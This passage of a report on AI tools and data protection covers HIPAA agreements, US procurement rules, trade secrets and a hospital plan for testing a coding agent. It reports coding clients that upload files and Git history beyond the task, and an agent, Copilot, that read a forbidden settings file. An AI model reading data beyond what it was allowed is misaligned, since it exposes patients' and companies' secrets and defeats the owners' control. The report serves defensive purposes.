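HIPAA requires a hospital's business associate agreement (BAA) with an AI developer to limit what the developer may do with patient information. The agreement must also require the developer to protect the information, report breaches and hold its own suppliers to the same rules. When the contract ends, the developer must return or destroy the information if feasible.

If patient data reaches a developer without a BAA, the hospital has to presume a breach, even if nobody read the data. It must notify patients within 60 days of discovering the breach unless it can show a low probability that the information was compromised. The factors include how sensitive the data was, who received it, and whether anyone acquired or viewed it. Only the developer has evidence about the last factor, which is the access stage. A hospital whose staff had used Grok Build on a project with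 patient files would have struggled to show a low probability of compromise in July 2026, when Axios could not establish whether anyone had opened the uploads.

HIPAA also generally limits disclosures to the minimum necessary for the purpose. The exception for treatment does not cover software maintenance. An upload that goes well beyond the task can therefore break the law even if the developer has signed a BAA.

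Coverage can also depend on the model. Anthropic has separate rules on which configurations may use its strongest models, the Covered Models, under a BAA. A hospital that has signed a BAA should check those rules before an administrator turns on a new model, because signing alone doesn't guarantee coverage.

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule does not by itself violate HIPAA, but it conflicts with any promise a hospital has made that no outside company would keep the data, such as one in the consent form for a medical study. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) warned in June that a supplier can switch its product to a new model before the customer has assessed that model. A hospital that buys a note-taking tool built on Claude may therefore become subject to a new retention period without changing anything itself. Some of these products may now offer customers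 zero data retention (ZDR) under terms agreed with Anthropic, so the hospital has to ask the toolmaker whether its product does.

Under US health department guidance, a cloud company that stores encrypted patient data is a business associate even if it has no key, so a customer that holds the keys itself still needs a business associate agreement (BAA) with the company.

### Government and defence

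Governments often ban risky tools. Australia barred DeepSeek's products from government devices in February 2025, and other governments imposed similar restrictions. The same month, the mobile security company NowSecure reported that DeepSeek's iPhone app had switched off the Apple feature that blocks unencrypted connections and was sending some registration and device data unencrypted. The app encrypted other data with an outdated cipher, but every copy contained the same key, so anyone who extracted it from one copy could decrypt data from the others. NowSecure also found data going to servers run by ByteDance, TikTok's owner. South Korea's privacy regulator later found that DeepSeek had sent prompts to a ByteDance affiliate without the users' consent.

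Better encryption would have fixed only part of this, because TLS doesn't protect data from the company that receives it. DeepSeek stores data in China, where the authorities can compel companies to cooperate. These findings concern the app and the company's servers. DeepSeek also publishes model weights, and an agency that runs them on its own isolated machines sends DeepSeek nothing, though it still has to consider whether the model is safe to use.

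Some bans on AI tools have little to do with data. In early 2026, the US government ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) refers to the "very public breakup" that followed. The dispute was reportedly about the conditions Anthropic placed on the use of its models, so the order is not evidence that Anthropic's tools secretly sent data to the company.

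For classified work, agencies can cut off almost all contact between an AI tool and its developer. In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had put OpenAI's GPT-4 on a cloud for US intelligence agencies that was cut off from the internet. The model was static, so it could read files but not learn from them. With this kind of setup, the developer can't receive telemetry or check prompts for abuse, so the agency has to do its own monitoring. Someone also has to bring in each update.

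Ordinary agencies depend on contracts. In early 2026, the US General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the federal government, published its first draft of a contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft prohibited contractors from training models on government data, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). A second draft in June kept the prohibition and, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), replaced a ban on foreign-made AI components with a preference for American models. The final clause took effect on October 19, and GSA still plans to put it through formal rulemaking.

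The law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* describes three provisions relevant to hidden data flows. The clause overrides conflicting terms of service, so an employee who clicks "I agree" can't waive the government's protections. Contractors must report a material violation within 72 hours. The clause also defines "government usage context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or support inferences about its nonpublic activities.

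That definition could cover telemetry. A report that a tool ran for 6 milliseconds reveals little on its own, but thousands of reports with an organisation's identifier and the time of day could show which office was working through the night before an announcement. A draft summarised on LexBlog shows how the definition was meant to work. The government would own metadata and logs, except for technical data that contained no government usage context.

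The clause generally doesn't apply to AI that contractors use internally and don't deliver to the government, according to Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. A contractor's software engineers might therefore use a coding agent on an agency's project without triggering the clause, though other security rules may apply. Where it does apply, contractors demonstrate compliance largely through documents, including signed "attestations" from subcontractors, rather than the kind of cryptographic proof that Apple's servers provide. The government reserved the right to run automated tests of the model for bias, truthfulness and safety, but a right to test the client's traffic would do more to reveal hidden data flows.

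### Proprietary code and trade secrets

In the United States, information qualifies as a trade secret only if it has value because others don't know it and its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Sharing it with a supplier doesn't necessarily end the protection, but the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that owners lose protection by disclosing the secret to people who have no duty to keep it confidential. A company therefore has a fairly strong claim to trade secret protection for code it shares with a coding agent under business terms that include a confidentiality clause. The claim is much harder to defend if an employee shares the code through a personal account, because consumer terms usually impose no comparable duty on the tool's developer.

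The owner never chose to disclose the extra files sent in a hidden upload. A company whose code went to xAI or Z.ai before the reports came out could argue that it took reasonable care and that the developer obtained the code improperly. That argument weakens if the company keeps using an affected version after learning about the uploads. Blocking the tool and demanding deletion in writing, as Chengming did, helps show that the company still treats the code as secret.

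The company also has to replace every credential in the uploaded history, including those since deleted from the current files. Rewriting the history now doesn't change the uploaded copy. The company has to search every saved version, revoke each password or key with whoever issued it, and check the access logs for any use since the first possible upload.

The search has to cover everything the client took. A Git bundle like Grok Build's normally contains only commits that a branch or tag still leads to. ZCode packed the whole .git folder, which can also hold discarded commits, because Git usually keeps those for at least a month. If the client could read the home folder, the search should also cover SSH keys and cloud credentials. A company that doesn't know when the uploads began should go back to when the tool was installed.

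### A coding agent for a hospital software team

A hospital whose software engineers want to use a cloud coding agent on its appointment system needs a BAA first, even if they don't plan to send the agent any patient data, because patient data also turns up in error logs and old test files. If 12 engineers each run five sessions a day for 220 days a year, the team runs 13,200 sessions. If one session in 500 opens a file with a real patient in it, the developer receives patient data about 26 times a year. Without a BAA, the hospital would have to assess each of these as a possible breach.

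The team first decides which data the agent may read.

| Data | Where it turns up | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's own code | Project folders | Cloud agent |
| Code licensed from the records system's supplier | Folders inside the project | Local model unless the supplier agrees |
| Passwords and keys | Settings files, project history, the engineer's home folder | No agent |
| Invented patient records | Test database | Cloud agent |
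| Real patient records | Logs, old test files, the live database | Local model |

The four stages need different kinds of assurance. The team can test transmission itself. For retention, it should get zero data retention (ZDR) on the models and functions it will use, or write down a storage period that the hospital's other promises allow. Access and training depend on the contract. The team should find out whether the developer's reviewers can read flagged text, confirm that the BAA covers them, and check that nobody has turned on a setting that permits training.

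The team tests the tool on the hospital's own account and network, using a project with about 1 GB of random data so that a bulk upload will stand out. It plants different markers in a file that the task requires, a file that Git ignores, a file deleted from the history, a forbidden log with an invented patient, and a file in the folder above the project. Then it captures the traffic while the agent fixes a small bug. Only the marker from the required file should appear. The team repeats the test with each optional feature that the engineers want. If the developer uses a second layer of encryption that the team can't read, the team should reject the tool or get an explanation and a way to check it.

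**What to write into the contract.** A general promise of confidentiality would not have told ZCode's customers about the snapshots. The hospital should ask for:

- a list of everything the client sends, including background copies and telemetry, with a promise to send nothing else
- a BAA that names the coding agent, the models and the features, because a model or feature outside it would leave the hospital exposed
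- notice before any change to models, retention or subprocessors, with time to switch the tool off
- a deadline for reporting leaks of code as well as personal data
- written permission to inspect the client and record its traffic

A small hospital may not get all of this from a large developer. If it can get only two items, the BAA and the list are the most useful. The hospital can check the list against its own captures.

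The agent should run in a container that holds only the project, without the home folder or the live database's password. Telling the agent to avoid certain files is weaker protection. Copilot, for example, read a forbidden settings file. The database matters as much as the files, because an agent that runs a query sends the results to the model. It is best to give the agent a fresh copy of the current code without the history, which may contain old patient data and passwords. A proxy should allow the model requests and block upload paths, telemetry and personal accounts. The team should also turn off feedback buttons that share conversations, and web search unless the BAA covers it.

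**When to run locally.** When an appointment fails for one patient, an engineer may need to read real records to find the cause. That work belongs on a local model, running on a machine inside the hospital's network that can't reach the internet. The local model may be less capable, but the engineer can reproduce the fault with an invented patient and give that version to the cloud agent.

**When to retest.** The team should hold back each new version of the client until it passes the full test, and repeat that test whenever the developer changes its models, features or terms. Between full tests, it should run a short canary test every working day. If an upload begins just after a daily test, about 60 sessions could pass before the next test, compared with about 1,100 if the tests were monthly.

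If a forbidden marker appears, the team should disconnect the agent, save the capture and replace any credentials it could have read. It should also tell the hospital's privacy officer the same day, because the 60-day period for notifying patients may already have started.
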